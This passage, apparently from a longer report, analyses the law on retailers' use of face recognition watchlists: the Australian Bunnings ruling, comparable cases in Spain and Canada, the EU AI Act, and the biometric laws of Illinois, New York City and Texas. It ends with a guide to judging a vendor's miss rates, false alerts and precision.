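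Kind objected mainly to the number of people scanned. DMAW Lawyers' *Bunnings, Biometrics and the APPs* quotes her description of a "wholesale and indiscriminate collection" of data from hundreds of thousands of people to act against a relatively small number. If 300,000 people visited and 300 were on the list, Bunnings would have scanned a thousand people for each one on it. Kind concluded that the company could not reasonably have believed this was necessary. Bunnings applied for a review within days of her decision being published.

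### Why the tribunal disagreed

The Administrative Review Tribunal reconsidered the matter afresh and ruled on 4 February, the date in the OAIC's own citation of the case (ARTA 130 of 2026). An OAIC press release about the July guidance dates the decision to March, most likely because the Commissioner made a statement about it on 5 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner issued statement on Administrative Tribunal's decision*.

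The tribunal agreed with Kind that Bunnings had collected sensitive information about everyone it scanned, even though it held the data for only milliseconds. It also kept her test of whether the system suits the problem, whether there are alternatives and whether the intrusion is proportionate. But it reached the opposite conclusion on all three, largely because it understood the problem differently.

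Kind had argued that the problem was all crime in Bunnings stores, including crime by first-time offenders. The system looks weak on that definition, because no watchlist can catch first-time offenders. The tribunal accepted Bunnings' narrower definition, repeat offending by people the company already knew about. The two sides also disagreed about the word "necessary". Kind wanted it to mean essential. Bunnings relied on the OAIC's own published guidelines, under which it means more than helpful or convenient but less than indispensable, and the tribunal agreed with Bunnings. KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* sets out both sides' arguments on these two points.

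Bunnings had to show that it could reasonably believe, on the evidence, that scanning was necessary, not that scanning was in fact necessary. Its belief could be reasonable even if other sensible people would have disagreed. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* argues that the Commissioner had treated "reasonable belief" as something closer to proof. This difference in approach probably mattered to the outcome as much as any of the evidence.

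The evidence on violence came mostly from staff. The Otago Daily Times' *Crime 'entitled' Bunnings to snag shoppers' facial data* reported that a store manager in Box Hill, a suburb of Melbourne, estimated that his team faced threatening or abusive behaviour every two to three days. Bunnings' head of investigations and security told the tribunal that threatening situations were "the worst it has ever been". On theft, the company calculated that the top 10% of offenders accounted for at least 66% of its losses in an average financial year.

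That last figure helps explain why Kind and the tribunal judged the same system differently. The tribunal accepted Kind's point that Bunnings could recognise only a fairly small share of its offenders, but a few offenders can still account for most of the money lost. Bunnings' argument about violence, which neither figure measures, relied on timing. Staff who know at the door that a man has threatened people before can ask him to leave before he steals anything, and the tribunal found that this led to fewer violent incidents than confronting him afterwards. Staff also felt safer.

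KWM also mentions as evidence that the system generated a significant number of matches and alerts. This shows very little on its own, because Rite Aid's system also sent plenty of alerts and many of them were wrong.

In considering alternatives to face matching, the tribunal stressed that Bunnings is unlike most retailers. Its stores are huge, with several entrances and exits, and customers can drive into some areas. Anyone can pick up an axe or a drill from the shelves. Security experts told the tribunal that no other measure would consistently identify repeat offenders.

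The tribunal said that face matching was effective because it could examine nearly everyone who came in, but any system that picks listed people out of a crowd has to examine the whole crowd. Once a shop has defined its problem as known offenders who come back unrecognised, it has more or less ruled out guards, training and locked cabinets, however much those might reduce theft and violence. The OAIC seems to have noticed this risk. Its July guidance says that an alternative does not have to be equally effective, as long as the shop could practically use it towards the same outcome. It cites the Bunnings ruling for this, though the tribunal seems to have applied the test more leniently.

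The tribunal found the scanning proportionate mainly because of how the system handled data. It deleted the faces of unlisted people almost at once, nobody could rebuild a face from a template, and there was little chance of the data being hacked or sold. Holding Redlich's *Learnings from the Bunnings FRT appeal* (2026) explains that the tribunal considered the scanning less intrusive, and the problem it addressed more serious, than the Commissioner had.

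These are real protections, and a shop using Facewatch, which stores photographs for seven days, would have a weaker case on this point. Fast deletion protects the privacy of people the system does not match, but it does not help a customer whom a guard stops by mistake. The tribunal found that Bunnings had an adequate safeguard against that risk because its staff checked each match before acting. But a person had also checked the match before staff put the teenager out of a Home Bargains shop. And comparing two photographs cannot reveal that someone was wrongly put on the list, which is a real possibility when the list includes people the company only suspected.

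### What Bunnings got wrong anyway

The tribunal upheld the rest of the Commissioner's findings. Bunnings had not properly told customers what it was doing, because its signs at first mentioned only "video surveillance" and later said this "may include facial recognition". Its privacy policy did not mention face matching.

Bunnings had never written an impact assessment. It pointed out that it had taken legal advice, trained staff, restricted access to the system and set minimum security standards, but the tribunal found these steps piecemeal. According to an OAIC statement on the day of the ruling, the tribunal held that Bunnings should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" assessment of the risks.

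Bunnings won the argument about necessity without first setting out its reasons in a formal assessment. The tribunal heard the case in October 2025, almost seven years after the first camera went on. A written assessment might not have changed the company's decision to scan, but it would have had to address the signs. It might also have made Bunnings consider whether each of the 62 stores had the same problems as the worst ones. Squire Patton Boggs says these failures should be the easiest for a business to fix. A missing document is easy to supply, but an assessment written after the decision to buy is unlikely to stop a bad system.

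### Three retailers that lost

Kmart, an Australian department store chain, used face matching from June 2020 to July 2022 to catch people making fraudulent refund claims, as Sivell and Grassi (2025) describe in *From cameras to compliance*. The system scanned everyone who entered any of 28 stores and everyone who came to the returns counter. In August 2025 Kind decided this was unlawful. She found that the system was of limited use against fraud, that Kmart had less intrusive options, and that scanning thousands of people who were not suspected of anything was disproportionate. Kmart has asked the tribunal to review the decision, with hearings due in early 2027.

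In 2020 Mercadona, Spain's largest supermarket chain, began a trial of face matching in about 40 shops to find people with criminal convictions whom the courts had ordered to stay away from its stores or staff. In July 2021 the Spanish data protection authority fined it €3.15 million, reduced to €2.52 million for early payment. The authority imposed the fine even though Mercadona deleted the data of people who were not on its list within a fraction of a second.

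In April 2023 the privacy commissioner of British Columbia reported on four independently owned Canadian Tire stores that had used face matching between 2018 and 2021 to deal with theft and protect staff. The province's law requires consent and, separately, a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioner found that the stores had neither, so better signs would not have been enough. The stores removed their systems after they learned of the investigation.

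| Deployer | Problem it gave | Who was on the watchlist | What the law required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunnings, Australia | Repeat violence and theft | People it linked to violence, serious theft or refund fraud | Reasonable belief that scanning was necessary | Consent not needed; failed on notice, privacy policy and governance |
| Kmart, Australia | Refund fraud | People it suspected of refund fraud | Reasonable belief that scanning was necessary | Unlawful; under review |
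| Mercadona, Spain | Banned offenders coming back | People under court orders to stay away | One of a short list of special justifications | Unlawful; paid €2.52 million |
| Canadian Tire dealers, British Columbia | Theft and staff safety | People linked to earlier incidents | Consent and a reasonable purpose | Unlawful on both counts |

The clearest difference between the Bunnings and Kmart cases is the risk of violence. Refund fraud costs a store money, but by itself it does not put a cashier in danger. It also happens at one counter, where the fraudster has to approach an employee, who can ask for a receipt and identification. That makes it hard to justify scanning everyone at the front door. However, Bunnings also put people on its list for refund fraud, and it is not obvious that those entries would have been justified on their own.

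Kmart may do better on review than it did with the Commissioner. She decided the case before the tribunal accepted a narrow definition of the problem and a looser meaning of "necessary". Kmart could now argue that its problem was repeat refund fraudsters, and that it reasonably believed it needed to scan everyone to find them. It would then have to persuade the tribunal that scanning everyone was proportionate, without any incidents involving axes or death threats to support its case.

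Mercadona lost more because of the law than the facts. Its list was arguably the most carefully chosen of the four, because judges had decided who should stay away, whereas Bunnings relied on its own staff. But a court order against one man does not authorise a shop to scan everyone else. EU law's short list of special justifications does not include a shop's reasonable belief that it needs the system. The closest item is a substantial public interest, which must rest on a law that contains safeguards, and Spain had no such law for supermarkets. The UK inherited the same basic rule, though its regulator accepted Facewatch's purpose after the company narrowed its watchlist.

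Mercadona had also written an impact assessment. The regulator found it deficient, partly because it left out the risks to the company's own employees, whom the cameras also scanned. Mercadona lost, while the other retailer won on its main point without having written an assessment. The two companies faced different laws, so this is weak evidence about what assessments achieve. But it does suggest that regulators and tribunals decide these cases on the shop's reasons, and give an assessment little credit if those reasons are poor.

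British Columbia's commissioner asked whether a reasonable person would find the purpose appropriate, while the Australian tribunal asked whether Bunnings' own view was reasonable. Canadian Tire's dealers gave much the same reasons as Bunnings, but did not support them well enough to satisfy the commissioner.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act does not ban ordinary shops from using live face recognition. It prohibits "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible spaces for the purposes of law enforcement, with some exceptions. A shop is a publicly accessible space under the Act, and a watchlist camera identifies people remotely in real time. A retailer is outside the ban only because it is not carrying out law enforcement, which the Act defines as work by the police and similar authorities or on their behalf. The ban therefore doesn't apply to a shop that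 uses face recognition to keep thieves out for its own benefit, but it might apply to one that runs a police watchlist at the request of the police.

Legislators singled out the police partly because officers can act on a match, for example by arresting someone, and partly because constant surveillance can deter people from protesting. For other users they pointed to existing data protection law, under which Spain had fined Mercadona. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban that would have covered private companies too, but it was dropped in negotiations with national governments. Retailers fall outside the narrower ban, but they still need a justification under data protection law.

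The Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk, so shops and other deployers must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when they use the system to make or help make decisions about them.

The duty most likely to make a difference in a shop requires vendors to design face matching systems so that nobody acts on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Many shops would need an extra trained person for every alert. The second check helps less if both people compare the same two blurred photographs, since they may well make the same mistake.

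Data protection law requires an impact assessment before anyone systematically monitors a public area on a large scale. An ordinary shop does not also have to write the "fundamental rights impact assessment" that the Act requires of public bodies, private providers of public services and some lenders and insurers.

The ban on police use has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this type of system. The duties will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly. A retailer that installs cameras in 2027 could therefore avoid the two-person check for years, although data protection law would apply from the first day.

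### Did the Bunnings ruling set a high bar or open the door?

Kind did not appeal against the tribunal's ruling. In a March statement published by the OAIC, she said that the ruling confirmed "a high bar" and that retailers should treat it as a case study "rather than a green light". Many lawyers agree with her. *When is facial recognition technology lawful*, an article in the legal magazine LSJ, said that the decision depended heavily on Bunnings' circumstances and kept the Commissioner's framework. Holding Redlich expects that most other businesses will still need consent, which usually rules out face matching in shops open to the public.

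Others think face matching is now much easier to justify. Vladimirova, in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, argues that a business can now do without consent by claiming a risk based on its own employees' statements. She expects the same reasoning to spread to workplaces and schools. Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group, responded to the Bunnings ruling by calling for a ban on the technology in shops.

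Vladimirova exaggerates how little evidence Bunnings needed. The company had incident records, loss figures and testimony, and security experts told the tribunal that alternatives would not be adequate. But she has a good point about who decides, because all the evidence is the retailer's, as is the belief that the tribunal tests, and the hundreds of thousands of people scanned have no say in either.

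Bunnings is also less of a special case than it sounds. Its drive-through yards and shelves of axes are unusual and were a large part of the reasoning on alternatives, but other parts of the ruling apply to almost any large retailer. According to Pinsent Masons, the tribunal treated "reason to suspect" unlawful activity as a relatively low bar, and theft happens at every supermarket. Small groups of repeat offenders are common too. The Australian Retail Council, an industry body, says that 10% of offenders commit around 60% of all retail crime incidents (Kelly, 2026, *Retailers welcome WA's facial recognition tech trail*). The tribunal also designated its ruling as a guidance decision, so its non-judicial members must have regard to it in similar cases. Squire Patton Boggs thought the ruling left the door "ajar", and suggested open-air markets as another place with vehicles and potential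 weapons.

Retailers seem to have taken the ruling as encouragement. By September 2026 the two largest supermarket chains, Coles and Woolworths, were running trials, according to *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (Hawkesbury Gazette, 2026). They will find it harder than Bunnings to argue that their stores are unusual. Bunnings plans to use face matching across its whole Australian network, starting in South Australia in early 2027, according to iTnews's *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*. The tribunal had considered 62 stores that Bunnings had picked as high-risk. A quiet branch in a country town may not face the same offenders, even though it sells the same axes. Under the OAIC's guidance, a chain should consider whether such a store needs its own assessment.

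Bunnings says on its website that it will use the system only to protect people and to reduce organised crime and high-value theft. It no longer lists refund fraud as a separate reason. But its definition of "serious harm" includes verbal assault and intimidating behaviour, which could cover many angry customers, depending on how store managers read it. The company also described the rollout as decided while it was still completing its impact assessment. A late assessment is better than none, but it can more easily change how a system works than whether the company uses it. Bunnings also intends to install entry and exit gates at 70 sites by mid-2027. If gates and cameras arrive in the same stores around the same time, it will be hard to tell which of them reduced violence, and so whether the gates, which are less intrusive, would have been enough.

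Australian law does not require retailers to get permission before using face matching, although the Melbourne radio station 3AW said in December 2026 that Bunnings had "again been permitted" to use it (Daffey (2026), in *Tom Elliott questions how Bunnings will enforce facial recognition rollout*). A retailer makes its own assessment and switches on the cameras, and the regulator may investigate later. In Bunnings' case, the Commissioner's decision came almost three years after the trial had ended, and the tribunal's more than a year after that. Even if the legal standard is strict, several years may pass before anyone other than the retailer judges whether it has been met.

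Public opinion does not settle the dispute either. In the OAIC's surveys, the share of Australians who saw face recognition as one of the biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026. In polling for the Australian Retail Council, 81% supported using it to identify people who had threatened shop staff with a weapon. Both results are believable, because the retailers' question left out everyone else who has to be scanned to find the person on the watchlist.

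## Telling people and getting their consent

An Australian shop must show a good reason for scanning the faces of people who have not agreed to it. An Illinois shop needs no such reason, but it must get a signed release from each person before its software measures their face. New York City only requires shops to post a sign. Texas requires consent, but shoppers there cannot sue a business that fails to ask for it.

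### What the Illinois Act requires

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* in 2008, when companies were testing fingerprint payment in the state's grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. Legislators worried mostly about data theft, because a person can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. They had in mind customers who sign up for a service, and the Act's duties suit that case best.

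The Act covers most private businesses, including landlords, but exempts government agencies and the financial institutions that a federal privacy law covers. It protects fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of "hand or face geometry". It excludes photographs, so a shop doesn't need anyone's release to use an ordinary security camera. The duties begin when software measures the faces in the pictures. Facebook and Google argued that the exclusion also covers measurements taken from photographs, and federal judges rejected the argument early in each case.

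Before collecting a person's face geometry, a business must tell them in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep and use the data. It must then get a written release. Since August 2024 an electronic signature has been enough, and a tap on a screen can count if the person means it as a signature. A parent or other authorised person can sign for a child.

The business must also publish a policy on when it will permanently destroy the data. The Act requires destruction when the original purpose has been satisfied or three years after the person's last interaction with the business, whichever comes first. For a shopper who matches nobody on the watchlist, the purpose is satisfied as soon as the comparison is finished. A shop could keep a known thief's template for up to three years after his last visit, but it would break the rule if it never deleted anything.

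Passing the data to anyone else requires the person's consent, unless the law, a warrant or a subpoena demands it or a payment the person requested depends on it. A retailer may give the police a photograph of a thief, because photographs are outside the Act, but it may not volunteer the template made from it. Facewatch's British system, which can alert one shop to people another organisation enrolled, would be hard to run in Illinois.

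Businesses may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data, even with consent. This ban might apply to a vendor that charges one shop for matches against faces supplied by another, although the vendor would argue that it was selling software. Businesses must also protect the data with the reasonable care usual in their industry, and at least as well as they protect account numbers and similar information.

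The Act sets no accuracy requirements, so a shop with a release from every customer could repeatedly stop the wrong people without breaking it. It also has no exception for preventing theft or violence, the reasons most shops want face matching.

### What a missing signature costs

Any person "aggrieved" by a violation of the Act can sue, but no regulator enforces it. A court may award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if they are higher. It can also add legal fees and order the business to stop. The total award depends on who counts as aggrieved and what counts as one violation, and the Illinois courts have spent years on both questions.

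According to the complaint, a Six Flags amusement park took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint during a school trip in 2014, for a season pass his mother had bought online. The park allegedly gave the family nothing in writing and kept the print, though he never went back. Six Flags argued that he could not sue because he had suffered no harm, and an appeal court agreed. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court reversed, holding that a person who loses the chance to refuse has already suffered the injury that the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act was meant to prevent. It reasoned that private suits were the only means of enforcing the Act, so making people wait for further harm would defeat its purpose.

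The court added that "[c]ompliance should not be difficult". That was fair to say of Six Flags, which already had a sign-up process and could have added a form, but it is much less true of a shop.

The second question reached the same court in a case against White Castle, a hamburger chain that required employees to scan a fingerprint to see their payslips and use its computers. According to Justia's summary of *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc*, the company did not ask Cothron, an employee since 2004, for consent until 2018. White Castle argued that she had sued too late because her claim arose in 2008, when it first scanned her fingerprint after the Act took effect. In 2023 the court held that a new claim arises each time a company scans a person's fingerprint or sends the data to someone else. Cothron had therefore sued in time, but the ruling also multiplied what White Castle might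 owe. Wolak and Martinez report in *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders* that the estimate was more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers, or almost $1.8 million each.

According to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* (2023), the dissenting judges thought a person loses control of her fingerprint only once, when a company first takes it without permission. Their account of the injury is better than the majority's, though the majority's reading of the statute's wording is defensible. The majority acknowledged the worry about excessive damages and suggested that the legislature deal with it.

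The legislature amended the Act in August 2024. Under the amendment, a business that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, and the person can recover at most once. The same applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient.

Suppose a shop without releases scans 10,000 people on 20 visits each, making 200,000 scans.

| How the court counts | At $1,000 | At $5,000 |
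|---|---|---|
| Every scan | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Every person | $10 million | $50 million |

The amendment in effect divides the damages a business may owe by the number of times it scanned each person. It helped employers most, because staff may scan a finger several times a day for years. A supermarket with regular customers also gained a lot, but a souvenir shop whose customers come once gained almost nothing.

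A shop could owe more or less than the lower figures. The limit applies separately to collection and to disclosure, so a shop that also sent templates to its vendor without consent might owe each person a second sum. A lawyer could also argue that cameras at the entrance and at the self-checkout are different methods of collection. But a court may award less, because the Illinois Supreme Court has described damages under the Act as discretionary.

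### Whether the lower figure reaches older cases

Several trial judges ruled that the amendment did not apply to the many suits filed before it passed. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, overturned those rulings in Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad. One truck driver in the litigation had made about 1,500 scans, which would have come to $7.5 million at $5,000 each, according to HRD's *Seventh Circuit limits BIPA damages to one recovery per employee* (2026).

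Illinois courts apply a change in remedies to pending cases, but a change in substantive rights only to later conduct. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains why the Seventh Circuit treated the amendment as a change in remedies. The legislature had altered the section on damages and left the duties alone, and because damages were discretionary, nobody had been guaranteed a particular sum. Although the ruling cut one driver's maximum claim from $7.5 million to $5,000, its reasoning follows fairly naturally from what the Illinois Supreme Court had written about damages.

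That court could still disagree, since it has the final word on Illinois law, as JD Supra's *BIPA Bellwether* points out. After the April ruling, the law firm Thompson Coburn noted that the state's appellate courts had not yet addressed the question. The ruling may also push cases against smaller shops into state courts, which it does not bind. Under the rules for large class actions, a case generally needs more than $5 million at stake to get into federal court, or more than 5,000 people at $1,000 each. Even so, lawyers expected the ruling to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

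Large classes can still produce claims worth billions of dollars. By early August 2026 the Seventh Circuit had refused to hear Apple's appeal against a class action over face scans on iPhones, a case worth up to $32.5 billion (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). At $1,000 each, that figure would require 32.5 million people, but Illinois has fewer than 13 million residents. At $5,000 each, it implies 6.5 million people. A supermarket chain that scanned everyone who entered its Illinois stores for a few years could easily face a class of a million.

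### Why a shop cannot collect signatures at the door

A shop must get a signed release from each visitor before scanning them. With 3,000 visitors a day, it would have to stop each one, explain what it was collecting and for how long, and wait for a signature. At 30 seconds each, this would take 25 hours of reading and signing every day. Several people could sign at once on their phones, so the queue may not be the biggest problem.

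Handling refusals is the bigger problem. People have a right to refuse, but a camera over the entrance films everyone who walks under it, and face recognition software has to measure a person's face before it can exclude her. The shop could open a second entrance without a camera, but shoplifters would prefer to use that one. The shop would also need releases from the people on its watchlist, including thieves whose names it doesn't know.

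A shop could instead turn away everyone who refuses a face scan. A warehouse club with paid membership could probably do this, because its customers already sign up before they shop. But if the only supermarket or pharmacy in a neighbourhood did it, residents would have to accept a scan to buy food or medicine locally, and their signatures would be poor evidence that they were willing.

Consent works reasonably well when the person gets something from the system, such as a quicker way through a turnstile or into her building. She has a reason to sign up, and if she declines, she can be offered a key fob or a paper ticket instead. A watchlist search offers her at most a safer shop, which she would get whether or not she signed. The Illinois Act's consent requirement therefore comes close to banning live watchlists in ordinary shops, although it was not drafted as a ban.

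A retailer could try to avoid these duties by arguing that it collects nothing. In Barnett v. Apple, a 2022 case over face and fingerprint recognition on Apple's devices, an Illinois appeal court took "capture" to mean recording something in a permanent file, according to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau. A system that deletes an unmatched template within milliseconds, as Bunnings' did, arguably captures nothing in that sense. But the Act also covers data that a business "otherwise obtain[s]", and Bunnings lost the equivalent argument in Australia. Apple won partly because the data stayed on phones under their owners' control, whereas a supermarket controls the data on its own server.

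### The suits against shops

Target, Home Depot and Macy's have all faced suits under the Act, but the known rulings leave open what their cameras actually measured.

Four Illinois residents sued Target in May 2024 on behalf of shoppers in the state, alleging that it ran face recognition on its security cameras to catch shoplifters without giving written notice or getting consent. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case that November, as JURIST reported in *Federal court allows illegal data collection claims against Target to move forward* (2024). At that stage, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling is not evidence that Target scanned anyone.

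Home Depot has faced at least two lawsuits over face scanning in Illinois. A 2019 suit alleged that its cameras made "faceprints" of customers and followed them through the store to the checkout, as part of a theft-prevention system in all 76 of its Illinois shops, according to Biometric Update. On 1 August 2025, a Chicago shopper, Benjamin Jankowski, sued over the company's self-checkout machines after noticing a green box around his face on the screen, according to Retail Customer Experience (2025). He also objected to Home Depot's policy of keeping face data as long as reasonably necessary, when Illinois privacy law sets a limit of three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Home Depot Face Scans Said to Violate Illinois Privacy Law* (2025).

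The green box is weaker evidence than it looks, because software can draw a box around a face after only detecting it, as a phone camera does when it focuses. To recognise the person, the software must also measure the face in enough detail. In a 2024 case against Meta, a federal appeals court in California held that a face scan that cannot identify anyone falls outside the Illinois Act, although that decision does not bind courts in Illinois. Home Depot might have relied on it if Jankowski had continued. He withdrew the suit three months after filing it, and the judge dismissed it on 31 October without prejudice, so he may file it again. Neither side explained the withdrawal, according to The National Law Review's *Home Depot Facial Scan Lawsuit Voluntarily Dismissed* (2025).

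In the Macy's case, shoppers accused the department store of using Clearview AI, a service that compares a photograph with billions of pictures gathered from the internet. A retailer using the service supplies the photograph and Clearview measures the face, so a court first has to decide whether the retailer collected any face geometry. Macy's asked the court to dismiss the case, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

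The leading Illinois rulings, by contrast, came from lawsuits by people who knew they had scanned a finger. Cothron could describe exactly what White Castle had collected from her and when. A shopper sees a ceiling camera that looks like any other, and only the retailer and its vendor know what software is behind it, so she can't sue unless she somehow finds out. The Act therefore works best against companies that collect data openly but neglect the required paperwork, and worst against a retailer that hides its system, as Rite Aid did.

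### New York City's sign, and what Wegmans put on it

Since July 2021, New York City has required shops, restaurants and entertainment venues that collect customers' biometric data to post a clear sign in plain language near every customer entrance. They may not sell the data, but they do not need anyone's consent to collect it. A customer who finds no sign must write to the shop before suing. The shop can avoid the suit by posting one within 30 days, so it can wait for a complaint before complying. If it still does not post one, a court can award the customer $500.

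For example, Wegmans, a supermarket chain with more than 100 stores, followed the rule in January 2026 by putting up small signs in its Manhattan and Brooklyn stores. According to Central Current, the signs said that Wegmans "collects, retains, converts, stores or shares" biometric data, which might include face recognition, eye scans and voiceprints. Shoppers understandably concluded that the supermarket was recording their eyes and voices.

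Wegmans then said in a statement that it uses only face recognition, in a small fraction of its stores, to identify people it previously flagged for misconduct. It denied collecting retinal scans or voiceprints. *Shoppers question biometric data collection at Brooklyn Wegmans* (Flaks, 2026) reports that the company also said it does not share the information with third parties, although the sign includes the word "shares". During an earlier pilot, management had promised to delete shoppers' data (WABC, *Signs at NYC Wegmans stores say biometric data kept to increase security*, 2026), but the new signs referred to keeping it.

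The most likely explanation is that Wegmans copied the legal text instead of describing its cameras. "Collects, retains, converts, stores or shares" is the city law's list of activities that trigger the duty, and its examples of biometric data include eye scans and voiceprints. Lawyers have good reason to copy the law, since leaving something out could break it, while listing too much probably does not. But shoppers can't tell from the sign whether the shop keeps a list of 50 violent offenders or a recording of every customer's voice. Bunnings' signs had the opposite fault of being too vague.

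Still, the law made Wegmans disclose information that it gives nowhere else. Its statement describes the New York signs as "mandated signage". The company would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether it also scanned shoppers at eight stores in the Philadelphia area, and Central Current could not get an answer about the stores in central New York either. Those stores may or may not use the same system.

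The signs also led to news coverage, a public statement in which Wegmans narrowed what it claimed to do, and a state senator's promise to introduce a bill limiting the technology. Once a few people noticed the signs and reporters wrote about them, the company had to answer, even if most shoppers never read them. Prompting this kind of scrutiny may be the most useful thing a sign does.

### Whether shoppers notice, and what they can do if they do

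The Wegmans reports quote people who had learned about the cameras, so we can't tell from them how many others walked past the sign without looking at it. One shopper told News 12 that she didn't mind the cameras if she was innocent, but did not want "my face sitting in a database". Wegmans says it uses the data only to find people it has flagged, which might have reassured her, but the sign suggested otherwise. She had read the sign and understood it as well as anyone could, and may still have been left with a mistaken idea of the system.

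In early 2022, while Kmart was still using face matching, the Australian consumer group CHOICE surveyed more than 1,000 households. About three quarters of respondents did not know that retailers were using face recognition, though some may never have visited a shop that did. A better test would be to ask people leaving a shop with a sign about its cameras whether the cameras had compared their faces with a list. A retailer could do this in an afternoon.

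A shopper who understands the sign and objects can only leave. The privacy expert Ben Winters argued that Wegmans' practice lacked meaningful consent, according to The Packer's *Wegmans Under Fire for Storing NYC Shoppers’ Facial Scans, Eyes, Voices*. Someone with several supermarkets nearby can go elsewhere. But the chairman of the city's Bodega Association, which represents corner shops, has told the city council that he encourages members to install face recognition. If many of them do, people will see the same sign on many doors and soon stop reading it.

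A sign could be more useful if it explained that the shop compares faces with a list of people accused of theft or violence, how soon it deletes images of everyone else, who runs the software, and how to complain about a wrong match. The complaint instructions matter most to someone a guard has just stopped, because she may not otherwise know that a camera was involved.

### Texas

Texas requires a business to inform people and get their consent before capturing their face geometry for a commercial purpose. Consent does not have to be in writing, so a retailer could argue that a customer who walks past a clear sign has agreed. The business must destroy the data within a reasonable time, normally no later than a year after the purpose for collecting it ends.

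Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation. The state obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 and nearly as much from Google in 2025, in a settlement that also covered location tracking. The reading list in Cybersecurity Law Report's *BIPA Litigation Dynamics Following Seventh Circuit Clay Decision* indicates that lawyers still treat the Google settlement as a warning about biometric data. But the attorney general chooses which companies to pursue, and both of these were technology companies with millions of users. A shopper whom a Texas supermarket scans without asking cannot sue under this law and must rely on the attorney general to act.

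An amendment that took effect in January 2026 also narrowed the Texas law by exempting AI systems that a business deploys to prevent or detect fraud, harassment or "any other illegal activity". The exemption probably covers a watchlist of shoplifters. If so, shops in Texas don't need consent for the use of face matching they want most, though they still need it for other uses.

| | Illinois | New York City | Texas |
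|---|---|---|---|
| Before scanning | Written notice and a signed release | A sign at every customer entrance | Notice and consent, not necessarily written |
| Who can sue | Anyone scanned | A customer, after giving the shop 30 days to put up a sign | The attorney general |
| Sum | $1,000 or $5,000 a person | $500 for a missing sign | Up to $25,000 a violation, paid to the state |
| Scanning to prevent theft | No exception | The sign is still required | Probably exempt since January 2026 |

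## Choosing a vendor and testing its system

A shop can have a good reason to scan its customers, tell them about it properly, and still buy a system that flags the wrong people. The biometric laws of Illinois, New York City and Texas set no standard of accuracy, which leaves the checking to the buyer. The buyer is often a security manager or shopkeeper with no background in face matching, and the vendor's brochure has a single percentage. One percentage cannot describe both kinds of error the system can make, which are missing people on the watchlist and alerting on people who are not on it.

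### Miss rate, false alerts and precision

A buyer needs these figures instead:

- miss rate = visits by listed people that set off no alert ÷ all visits by listed people
- false positive identification rate = false alerts ÷ all visits by people not on the watchlist
- alert precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

The College of Policing, in *Terminology*, calls the middle rate the false alert rate and divides by everyone who passes the camera. In a shop, this gives almost the same result as dividing by unlisted people only, because nearly everyone who passes is unlisted.

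Suppose a shop has 10,000 visits in a week, 10 of them by people on its watchlist, and the system detects 9 of the 10. The miss rate is 10%. If the system also sends one false alert for every 1,000 visits by unlisted people, the other 9,990 visits produce about 10 false alerts. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is then 9 ÷ (9 + 10), or about 47%. If it sends one false alert per 10,000 such visits, there is about one in the week, and precision is about 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. The miss rate is the same in both cases, but in the first, staff who trust the alerts will be wrong more than half the time.

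The general formula, with *p* for the share of visits made by listed people, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive identification rate, is:

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

A vendor can measure *m* and *f* before the sale, but *p* depends on the shop. If only one visit in 10,000 is by a listed person, the share of correct alerts from the better system above falls back to 47%. A chain that tests face matching in its most troubled store will therefore get better results than the same equipment will give in a quiet branch.

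### Watchlist size and the threshold

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has published a test that shows how these rates vary. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used street video from 2022 in which 401 volunteers, a mix of acting extras and police cadets, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff. Each volunteer did this about ten times, for a total of nearly 4,000 walks among ordinary crowds. The laboratory ran the video through Corsight's software twice. In one run, the watchlist included the volunteers' pictures, which gave the miss rate. In the other, it held only about 180,000 police custody pictures of other people, so any alert on a volunteer was false.

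At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale, the software recognised the volunteers on 89% of walks. It sent seven false alerts, a rate of 0.17%. The test used a watchlist of 180,000 pictures, and few shops would search that many. The software compares each face with every picture, so the false alert rate falls roughly in proportion to the size of the list. The laboratory expects one false alert per 5,700 people with a watchlist of 18,000, and one per 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. The miss rate hardly changes.

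The table applies the laboratory's rates to the shop with 10,000 visits, 10 of them by listed people.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alerts, 18,000 on the list | Precision | False alerts, 1,800 on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6% | 12 | 44% | 1.2 | 89% |
| 50 | 8% | 5.2 | 64% | 0.5 | 95% |
| 55 | 11% | 1.7 | 84% | 0.2 | 98% |
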